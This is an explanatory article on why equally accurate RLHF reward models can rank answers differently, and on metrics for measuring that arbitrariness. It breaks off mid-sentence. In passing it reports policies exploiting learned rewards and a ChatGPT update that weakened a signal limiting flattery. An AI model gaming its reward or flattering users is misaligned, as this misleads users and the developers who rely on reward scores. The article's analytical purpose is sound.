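# Arbitrariness in reward models: when equally accurate models disagree

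## Reward models and the problem of several equally accurate ones

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how much people would prefer that answer. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity.

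Training on the same comparisons can produce many reward models that predict human choices equally well but rank some answers in opposite orders. Which of these models a developer gets may depend on the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. If the ranking of two answers depends on the seed, it is arbitrary in the sense that nobody had a reason to choose it.

### From one comparison to a trained assistant

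In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

In an invented example, a tenant tells a language model that their landlord is keeping the deposit because of a scratched floor. The model generates two answers. Answer 1 is two lines long and amounts to "ask for an itemised bill". Answer 2 is longer, explains ordinary wear and includes a draft letter. An annotator, often a paid worker with written guidelines, reads both and picks answer 2. The prompt, the two answers and the label recording the annotator's choice make up a preference pair. Training sets hold a great many of these pairs. HH-RLHF, a public set from the AI company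 Anthropic, had 112,052 when a team at Amazon considered it for their own model (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Rufus-Air*).

A developer usually builds the reward model from a pretrained language model, called the base model, by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. The method also works for specialist purposes. *FLOORA* (2026), for example, used it to score architectural layouts.

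The label then has to become a training signal. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer to another equals its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, the probability that answer 2 beats answer 1 is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

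P(answer 2 beats answer 1) = σ(r₂ − r₁), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Suppose that early in training the reward model scores the tenant's answer 1 at 0.8 and answer 2 at 0.3. The formula gives a 38% chance that a person prefers answer 2, although the annotator preferred it. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, here 0.97. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which here means raising answer 2's score relative to answer 1's. Once answer 2 leads by one point, the loss is down to 0.31. The algorithm reduces the loss over all the pairs together, so an adjustment that lowers it for one pair may raise it for another.

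Lambert notes that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A single score therefore means little. When Chang and colleagues ran one reward model on several datasets, the answers annotators preferred in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23, while the answers annotators rejected in Arena Human Preference averaged 12.08. They warn against ranking the datasets by such averages, because the scores have no common zero point.

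Developers judge a reward model chiefly by its validation accuracy. They set aside some preference pairs before training, then measure how often the trained model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose. The test set can be small. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of annotator disagreement, used 500 held-out examples from each dataset. On a test set of that size, a reward model whose true accuracy is 75% can easily score anywhere from 71% to 79%, depending on which pairs are included. "Equally accurate" therefore has to mean that the models' accuracies are within some tolerance of each other.

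A reward model's scores can steer a language model in two main ways. The simpler is best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged. The system draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this role is called the policy and is a probability distribution over possible answers. The algorithm samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting point, because a policy can learn to produce answers that score highly but that people do not like. In the tenant example, training might produce a policy that offers draft letters more often, including to people with quite different problems.

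### Where learned reward models are still in use

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and developers do much of their reinforcement learning with such verifiable rewards. A checking program cannot reach open-ended tasks, however, as Umer, Mohsin and Bilal (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, point out, and there developers still rely on preferences. (Some skip the reward model and train the policy on preference pairs directly.)

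The Amazon recipe is a recent example. It introduces a learned reward model in the last of its eight stages, "where no hard verifier exists". The team scored responses with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly released reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length. This stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended prompts with a language model as judge, from 38.6% to 53.0%. Chang and colleagues put this stage last because a learned reward is especially easy to exploit, and they caution that a higher score does not always mean a better response. Because they used an existing reward model, they also inherited every training choice its developers had made, including the random seed.

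NVIDIA has moved to a generative reward model, which it used for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). This is a large language model that reads two answers, writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each, then scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. Its training data still include human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry models.

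Companies with closed models disclose less. In May 2025 OpenAI described its updates to ChatGPT as supervised training on ideal responses followed by reinforcement learning with reward signals "from a variety of sources". One update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

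### Two reward models and one prompt

Suppose a developer trains two reward models, A and B, from the same base model and preference pairs, changing only the random seed. On 1,000 held-out pairs, each model gives the annotator's preferred answer the higher score 750 times. Both models then score two candidate answers to a new prompt: "My brother wants to borrow money for the third time this year. Should I lend it to him?" One answer plainly recommends refusing and suggests how to word the refusal. The other lists things to weigh and leaves the decision to the user.

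Reward model A scores the recommendation at 2.1 and the list at 1.4. Reward model B scores them at 0.6 and 1.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A's scores imply a 67% chance that a person would prefer the recommendation, and B's imply 29%. Best-of-n would return the recommendation with A and the list with B. Reinforcement learning with A would push the policy in the opposite direction on this pair from reinforcement learning with B.

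The accuracy figures do not help the developer choose between the models, because they do not show which pairs each model gets wrong. Each model makes 250 errors. The two models agree on every pair in the test if they fail on the same 250, but they disagree on 500 pairs, half of the test, if their errors do not overlap at all. A developer who trains only one reward model never learns that an equally accurate model could have preferred the other response in some pairs.

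### The history of the idea

Statisticians knew the general problem long before reward models existed. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime agree on the facts but tell very different stories about them. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could likewise produce a quite different decision tree with almost exactly the same accuracy.

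Breiman was worried about explanation. If several equations fit equally well but each makes different variables look important, a scientist should not infer the truth from any one of them. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) addresses the same problem and formally defines the set of competing models, called a Rashomon set. For a chosen reference model and tolerance, the set contains every model in a given class whose expected loss exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance. The definition also applies to reward models, with accuracy in place of loss.

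Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, turned from explanations to predictions. If two models work differently but make the same predictions, the difference matters only to the scientist. When equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same person, the choice of model determines what happens to that person. Marx and colleagues called this predictive multiplicity and illustrated it with 100 data points in four equal groups, arranged so that no straight line can separate the positive cases from the negative ones. A linear classifier can get at most three groups right. Four classifiers do this, each misclassifying a different group. All four are 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree on 50 points, and there is no point on which all four agree.

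Real data gave a less extreme but still worrying result. Marx and colleagues examined records used to study COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of the people in the data, a measure called discrepancy. For 44% of the people, the prediction depended on which model within that margin was chosen, a measure called ambiguity.

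*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a systematic review, covers 80 papers with multiplicity as a central theme and sorts the choices behind a model into three types. Developers make intentional choices knowing their effect, and conventional choices out of habit, convenience or a lack of alternatives. The effect of an arbitrary choice shows only after training, and the standard example is the random seed. The review adds that few real choices belong wholly to one type. For example, a developer may pick a reward model's base model for its price or licence, but neither is a reason to prefer frank advice about lending money to a list of considerations.

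Nearly all of this literature concerns classifiers, which sort cases into categories. Its terms also apply to a reward model if we treat each preference pair as a case and the higher-scoring answer as the prediction. Neural networks also meet the two conditions under which, according to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), two models trained on identical data can disagree. The class of models is not convex (an average of two models in the class may fall outside it), and training involves randomness.

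### What an arbitrary judgment is not

An arbitrary judgment is a preference between two answers that flips between equally accurate reward models, when those models differ only in choices that nobody had a reason to make one way or the other. Researchers can test for one by retraining the model with only those choices changed. Arbitrary judgments are easy to confuse with errors, disagreement among people, and the ordinary randomness of a chatbot's replies.

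A judgment is wrong when it goes against the preference that the reward model is supposed to predict, or against the facts. Such errors can be stable. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to the training of a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, during which the company had unknowingly rewarded such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. If every possible retraining of the reward had favoured goblins, the judgment would have been wrong but not arbitrary. An arbitrary judgment may also be right. When two reward models disagree about a pair that has a correct label, one of them must match the label, and a developer who deployed that one got the right judgment by luck, which validation accuracy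 counts as a success.

People also disagree with each other. Six annotators in ten might favour the plain recommendation about the brother's loan and four the list, and this disagreement would exist even if there were only one reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent it, since a score difference of 0.4 corresponds to a 60% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Human disagreement makes arbitrary judgments more likely, because a small change in training can reverse a small gap between scores. But a reward model can also be arbitrary on a pair about which people nearly all agree, if nothing in its training data resembled that pair.

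Finally, a chatbot may give different answers to the same question because it samples each answer from the policy's probability distribution. The developer can adjust this randomness, and the user can see it by asking again. Ganesh and colleagues reserve the word "randomness" for arbitrariness that somebody controls on purpose, and note that it can be useful, for instance in preventing one system from rejecting the same person everywhere. Variation from a reward model's training seed is harder to see, because a trained Bradley–Terry model normally gives the same answer the same score every time. Its arbitrary judgments therefore look as firm as its well-founded ones. Generative reward models may sample the reasoning that leads to their scores, so their preferences can change between readings as well as between training runs. Separating the two kinds of variation requires repeated readings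 by the same trained model.

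## Why preference data fit many reward models equally well

Preference pairs rule out many reward models, but many others still fit the data equally well. Some differences among these models are harmless because they change scores without changing any ranking. Others can reverse a preference, and these arise when comparisons are few or noisy, or when a new answer is unlike any that annotators have compared.

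### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences, adding one constant to every score changes no probability. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and define a second reward model by

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C(x) can be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so C(x) cancels out of the difference:

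r′(x, y₂) − r′(x, y₁) = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)

The two reward models therefore predict the same probability for every pair and have the same training loss. In the example of the brother's loan, reward model A would fit the annotators' choices just as well if 10 were added to both of its scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model underdetermined for this reason in *Helping or Herding?* (2023).

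Adding C(x) to a reward function does not affect best-of-n, because it changes the score of every candidate answer to a prompt by the same amount. It also does not change the optimal policy in reinforcement learning, because a policy has to answer each prompt and receives C(x) whichever answer it gives. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method of training a policy directly on preference pairs, proves that the optimal policy stays the same even with a penalty for drifting from the starting point.

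The constant does cause trouble when someone combines scores from several reward models. Suppose models 1 and 2 each give answer X a score of 1 and answer Y a score of 0 on the same prompt, while model 3 gives X 0 and Y 1. The median score is higher for X. Adding 5 to both of model 1's scores and 3 to both of model 3's leaves every model's preference unchanged, but the median becomes 3 for X and 4 for Y.

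| | X | Y | X after the shift | Y after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

An average would still rank X first, because the constants add the same amount to both answers. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that medians and minimums are meaningless unless training fixes the constant. They propose a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. Ratings of single answers also fix the constant, since there is no second score to cancel it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) extends the point to reward models that learn both a mean and a spread for each answer. The mean and spread can be determined from the probabilities that an answer's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, but not from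 comparisons alone.

The evidence of an arbitrary judgment is therefore that two models prefer different answers, not that they give the same answer different raw scores.

### Which ambiguities change the best policy

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions a learner could not tell apart even with unlimited data. A reward function is partially identifiable if the data can only narrow it down to a group of candidates. Whether this matters depends on how the reward function will be used. If every candidate has the same best policy, a developer who wants only that policy can pick any of them.

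Their setting covers more than chatbots. An agent moves through a series of states, and a person compares whole or partial histories of what it did. Answering a prompt is the special case with a single step. One of the ambiguities they study, potential shaping, adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. With a single step, this reduces to the constant C(x).

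The table adapts their results to reward models and adds the effect of a penalty for drift.

| Change to the reward function | Can unlimited comparisons reveal it? | Can it change the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding C(x) to every answer to a prompt | No, if both answers always share a prompt | No |
| Multiplying all rewards by one positive number | Yes with Bradley–Terry noise, no without noise | Only if training penalises drift |
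| Stretching rewards unevenly but keeping their order | Yes with Bradley–Terry noise, not always without noise | Yes, if outcomes are uncertain or training penalises drift |
| Changing rewards for events that never occur in the training environment | No | Only if those events occur after deployment |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfectly reliable ones. If annotators always chose the better answer, their choices would show only the order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, repeated noisy comparisons also show how far apart two answers are, because a 60% majority indicates a small gap and a 90% majority a large one. An agent needs to know the size of the gaps to weigh risks. Suppose the worst of three outcomes is worth 0 and the middle one 1. An even gamble between the worst and the best is better than the middle outcome if the best is worth 3, but not if it is worth 1.5, although the order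 is the same in both cases.

Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty also depends on the gaps between their scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty.

The last row of the table is the most serious for a reward model, because a policy may produce answers that no annotator has compared with anything. Skalse and colleagues note that if the training and deployment environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. They also prove that, for expert demonstrations and some other data sources, even a small change in how actions lead to outcomes can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the change applies.

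These results describe an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons of every answer a policy might give and annotators who behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. In that case, all the reward models that still fit the data would rank the answers to each prompt identically. Arbitrary judgments exist because real preference data don't meet these conditions.

### Few comparisons, noisy labels and near-ties

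Ganesh and colleagues say that equally good models arise because information is lost in two ways. The process that generates labels is partly random, and developers see only a finite sample of its output. A larger or better sample reduces the second loss but cannot remove the randomness.

Typical preference datasets have far too few comparisons to estimate a separate score for each answer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that applies the Bradley–Terry model to language models. The leaderboard had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. A typical preference dataset compares each answer only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N answers, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes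 on the order of N log N comparisons.

A reward model needs fewer comparisons because it computes each score from features of the text, so a comparison between two answers also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a smooth enough true reward, the score differences a neural network learns converge on the true ones across most of the space of possible answers. With a finite dataset, the model has to extrapolate to answers that were not compared, and different training runs can extrapolate differently.

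Noise matters most for near-ties. If one answer leads by 0.2 points, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that 55% of people prefer it. A single label then favors the less popular answer 45% of the time, and the majority of 100 independent labels would still favor it about 13% of the time. Sun and colleagues assume in their theory that labels are no better than a coin toss for tied answers and become more reliable as the gap grows. In one of their examples, the true scores of answers to a prompt follow a bell curve, and annotators label about 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling the spread of the scores raises this to 77.8%.

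Suppose the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers varies across retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the average gap is 0.2 points, about a third of retrainings reverse the preference, but almost none do if the average is 2 points.

Label noise also enlarges the Rashomon set. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets and listed every small decision tree that came close to the best accuracy. On average, the number of such trees rose with the noise. Their predictions also tended to differ more, except in two datasets where the differences stayed about the same, probably because the original labels were already noisy. The paper proves that noise raises an upper bound on disagreement, but it has no lower bound showing that disagreement must rise.

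Simulations with neural reward models support the same conclusion. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) added noise to artificial comparisons and tested the resulting models on clean data. More noise increased regret, the reward lost by relying on the learned model, and made it vary more widely.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour on new answers

Validation accuracy covers only cases like those in the training data, so it is a limited guide for choosing among models that fit that data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar held-out performance. These models may behave differently on other kinds of input.

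D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the familiar problem of misleading data. A skin lesion classifier may rely on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots, because the ink predicts cancer in the training images. Retraining would reproduce that fault. When the training procedure is underspecified, retrained models fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average time they remain infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. Many pairs of values therefore fit the observed cases equally well, yet they can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The forecast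 depends on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as a × length + b × specificity, and in every training pair one answer is both one unit longer and one unit more specific than the other. The comparisons then depend only on the sum a + b, so weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit equally well, including on held-out pairs with the same pattern. But the first model scores a long, vague answer above a short, specific one, and the second does the reverse. *Learning from Failures* (2025) describes this as a long-standing problem for linear reward models built on a language model's internal representations, where many sets of weights can explain the same preferences. Real reward models have far more weights and messier data, but length and quality often go together in real answers too.

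In a test on real genetic data, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed only in which variant represented each cluster of closely correlated genetic variants. All performed about equally well on held-out British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. On participants whom the study classed as "non-British", their performance varied far more and was only weakly correlated with their performance on the British participants (a rank correlation of 0.135).

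Reward models are especially prone to this problem because developers use their scores to train the policy that produces the answers. As training raises the policy's rewards, its answers become less like the ones annotators compared. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with similar validation accuracy disagreed on these newer answers.

### How much disagreement accuracy permits

On the kind of pairs used to measure it, accuracy does limit disagreement. With only two possible preferences, two reward models conflict exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If the models err on shares e₁ and e₂ of the pairs, and both err on a share b, then

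disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

If two reward models have error rates e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share b of the preference pairs, they disagree on e₁ + e₂ − 2b of the pairs. Disagreement is therefore at most e₁ + e₂, which it reaches only if the models never err on the same pair. Two models with 70% accuracy disagree on 60% − 2b of the pairs. Since b can range from 0 to 30%, disagreement can range from 0 to 60%. If their errors are statistically independent, b is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and disagreement is 42%.

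Marx and colleagues prove a version of this bound for the whole Rashomon set. For a reference model with an error rate of e and a tolerance of ε, discrepancy is at most 2e + ε. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which implies that the distance between two sets of predictions cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the correct labels.

The bound can be far higher than the actual discrepancy. In the COMPAS records on rearrest, the best linear classifier had a training error of 32.7%, so the bound for a tolerance of one percentage point was 66.4%, but the measured discrepancy was about 17%. The classifier that disagreed most with the reference model had an error rate of 33.6%, so by the formula above, both were wrong on about 25% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 11%.

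Average disagreement across many models also has a lower ceiling than the 60% for a single pair. If a share a of the models in a large set get a case right, two models drawn at random conflict on it with probability 2a(1 − a). Semenova and colleagues use this to show that, when the tolerance is zero, average disagreement across all the distinct sets of predictions in a Rashomon set cannot exceed 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate. At 70% accuracy this limit is 42%, the same as for independent errors, and a tolerance of one percentage point raises it to about 45%.

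Adding models increases the share of cases on which at least two disagree, even if the average disagreement between pairs stays the same. If m reward models are each 70% accurate and err independently, they are all right on 0.7^m of cases and all wrong on 0.3^m, so at least two disagree on the remaining 1 − 0.7^m − 0.3^m. This share is also the group's ambiguity, whichever model serves as the reference.

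| Number of models | 70% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 32% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 65% |

A claim that nearly all of a reward model's judgments are arbitrary could thus be based on only ten models and an assumption of independence.

### Why errors overlap

Independence is a poor assumption, partly because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose two reward models are each right on 90% of easy pairs and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the models disagree on 34% of all pairs, not the 42% expected if two models with 70% overall accuracy erred independently.

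Human disagreement also makes reward models' errors overlap. If 70% of people favoured one answer in every test pair, and each label came from one randomly chosen person, two models that always picked the majority's answer would both score about 70%. They would also make the same errors, because they would never disagree.

Reward models can also share biases. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping some of the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. With half of the labels swapped, the data carried no information about preferences, but the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose to 0.39, from 0.16 with clean labels. If several reward models favour long answers, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

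Research on other uses of language models also finds that their errors overlap substantially. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. The models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel only about as informative as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, although independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

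If two models have the same error rate e, a correlation φ between their errors reduces their rate of disagreement to 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ). With 70% accuracy and the judges' correlation of 0.39, they would disagree about 26% of the time. Retrained reward models could well disagree less, since they share a base model and training data, but this cannot be determined from the judges' results.

A more direct clue comes from image classifiers. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same images with different random seeds. The two networks disagreed about as often as each was wrong, which is half the maximum possible at that error rate. If the same held for reward models, two models with 70% accuracy, trained on the same data with different seeds, would disagree on about 30% of preference pairs.

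Jiang and colleagues prove that the rule holds on average when the models' votes are well calibrated, so that if 80% of retrained models choose a label, it is correct 80% of the time. With two labels and a vote share of p for one of them, two random models conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). If the votes are calibrated, that label is correct with probability p, so a random model is also wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement grows, and that checking it on new data requires the labels the method was meant to do without. Preference data can also make the votes badly calibrated. In the imaginary test with 70% majorities, the models vote unanimously but match only 70% of the labels, so the disagreement rate is zero while the error rate is 30%.

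Theory therefore allows a wide range of disagreement between equally accurate models, and only retraining reward models and comparing their preferences can narrow it. The choice of answers for the comparison also matters. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring how errors overlap on answers that the optimised policy can reach, rather than inferring independence from the number of models or their developers' names. It also notes that an error shared by every model causes no disagreement.

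## How to measure the arbitrary share of judgments

Researchers have developed several ways to count conflicting predictions between classifiers. These also apply to reward models if we treat each one as a classifier of preference pairs. Given a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, a reward model predicts that people prefer the answer with the higher reward r(x, y). Two reward models conflict on a pair when they give the higher reward to different answers.

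The subtraction removes the constant C(x), which can make raw scores look very different without changing any ranking. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) computed the variance of the raw scores that ten reward models gave to the same answer, so some of that variance may come from C(x) and not from conflicting preferences. Computing the variance of the score difference within each pair would avoid this problem.

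### Measures of conflict

Two of the measures start from a reference model, usually the one a developer plans to deploy. Marx and colleagues define ambiguity as the share of cases on which at least one model in the Rashomon set contradicts the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model in the set contradicts it. If h₀ is the reference model and h(i) is the answer that model h prefers in preference pair i, then over n pairs

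ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(i) ≠ h₀(i)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(i) ≠ h₀(i)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. Ambiguity can use a different model for each pair, while discrepancy has to use one model for all of them. Ambiguity therefore tells a developer how many judgments depend on the choice of model, and discrepancy how many could change in a single switch.

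*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) defines arbitrariness without a reference model, as the share of cases on which at least two models in the set conflict. The name "any-conflict arbitrariness" distinguishes this measure from the general idea. When there are only two possible preferences and the reference model belongs to the set, the measure equals ambiguity, because if two models conflict, one of them must contradict the reference.

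Mean pairwise disagreement is the probability that two different models, picked at random from the set, conflict on a randomly chosen preference pair. Unlike the any-conflict measure, it distinguishes a preference pair that splits the models evenly from one on which only one model differs from the rest.

Self-consistency describes one case at a time. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, define it as the probability that two models from the same training procedure agree on that case. If B models are available, of which B₁ prefer answer 1 and B₂ prefer answer 2, the estimate is

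self-consistency = 1 − 2B₁B₂ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency equals 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when many models split evenly. A value of 0.7 means a split of roughly 82% to 18%. For the same set of models, average self-consistency is 1 minus mean pairwise disagreement. However, Cooper and colleagues count every model that the training procedure produces, whereas the Rashomon set includes only those that are accurate enough.

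### Five reward models and ten preference pairs

Suppose five reward models, M1 to M5, judge the same ten preference pairs and each gets three wrong, so all five have an accuracy of 70%. In the table, ✓ means that a model preferred the same answer as the annotator, and ✗ means that it preferred the other one.

| Pair | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | Chance that two of the models conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
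| 1 to 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0% |
| 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |
| 6 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |
| 7 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 60% |
| 8 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 60% |
| 9 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0% |

At least two models conflict on each of pairs 5 to 9, so any-conflict arbitrariness is 50%. Relative to M1, ambiguity is also 50%, but discrepancy is 20% because each of the other models conflicts with M1 on exactly two pairs. Relative to M3, ambiguity is still 50%, but discrepancy is 40% because M3 and M4 conflict on four pairs.

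Mean pairwise disagreement, the average of the last column over all ten pairs, is 24%. A developer could truthfully report either that half of the judgments are arbitrary or that swapping one model for another would change about a quarter of them on average.

None of these measures detects that all five models are wrong on pair 10. The models agree, so the pair's self-consistency is 1. On pair 9, M4 disagrees with the other four models and is the only one that is right. Cooper and colleagues likewise note that a classifier's self-consistency doesn't depend on the correct label, so a procedure can be perfectly self-consistent and still inaccurate.

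In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) work out the maximum possible disagreement. If r of K models are wrong on a preference pair, then r(K − r) combinations of two models disagree on it. For a fixed total number of errors, disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over the pairs. The five reward models make 15 errors on ten pairs. Spread evenly, these errors would leave one model wrong on each of five pairs and two models wrong on each of the other five. Two models chosen at random would then disagree 50% of the time, about twice the actual rate.

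In general, let μ be the average number of models that are wrong on a pair, and δ the fractional part of μ. Singh and Castillo prove that

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Two models that are each 70% accurate can disagree on up to 60% of judgments. With more models at that accuracy, the maximum average disagreement between pairs falls to 50% for five models and close to 42% for very many. The bound is tight, meaning that some arrangement of errors reaches it. Developers can compare the disagreement they observe with this maximum.

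### Why the number of models matters

As with independent errors, adding models can raise any-conflict arbitrariness but can't lower it, and the expected rate of pairwise disagreement stays the same.

The five reward models illustrate this. The table averages each measure over every possible selection of two, three, four or five of them.

| Models selected | Any-conflict arbitrariness | Mean pairwise disagreement |
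|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 36% | 24% |
| 4 | 44% | 24% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% |

If a share p of all retrainings prefers answer 1, the chance that m independent retrainings include at least one conflict is 1 − pᵐ − (1 − p)ᵐ. This chance depends on the number of models as well as on how stable the judgment is. If only one retraining in a hundred reverses the preference on a pair, a study with 35 models has a 30% chance of finding a conflict on it, and a study with 100 models has a 63% chance, even though the judgment is equally stable in both.

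Ganesh and colleagues classify measures of multiplicity by whether they can fall when the set of models grows. Ambiguity, discrepancy and Rashomon Capacity (explained below) never fall, but self-consistency can rise or fall. Removing models therefore can't increase the first three measures, which is useful to someone who wants to reduce arbitrariness. But their values mean little unless researchers also report how many models they compared and how they found them.

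Singh and Castillo distinguish procedural multiplicity, which concerns how often models from a particular training procedure disagree, from existential multiplicity, which concerns whether any acceptable model could reverse a given prediction. A developer who wants to know how much of a reward model's behaviour was down to luck usually needs to know the procedural multiplicity, which mean pairwise disagreement measures. A user who objects to a particular judgment may care instead about whether any acceptable model could reverse it.

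A developer can also set a threshold between the two, for instance by counting only preference pairs on which at least 40% of the models prefer the less popular answer. In the example, pairs 7 and 8 meet that condition, so the share is 20%. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, likewise recommend measuring conflict for each case. They argue that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets, and that models with high overall accuracy can still disagree on a particular case.

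### Near-ties and firm conflicts

Counting how often reward models rank two answers differently gives every conflict the same weight. If one model implies a 51% chance that people prefer answer 1 and another implies 49%, they conflict even though both put the pair close to a tie. Two models that imply 85% and 10% conflict more seriously.

Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, propose a measure that captures the difference. Each model in the Rashomon set gives a case a probability distribution over the possible labels. For a preference pair, that is the Bradley–Terry probability of each answer winning. Rashomon Capacity measures how widely these distributions are spread:

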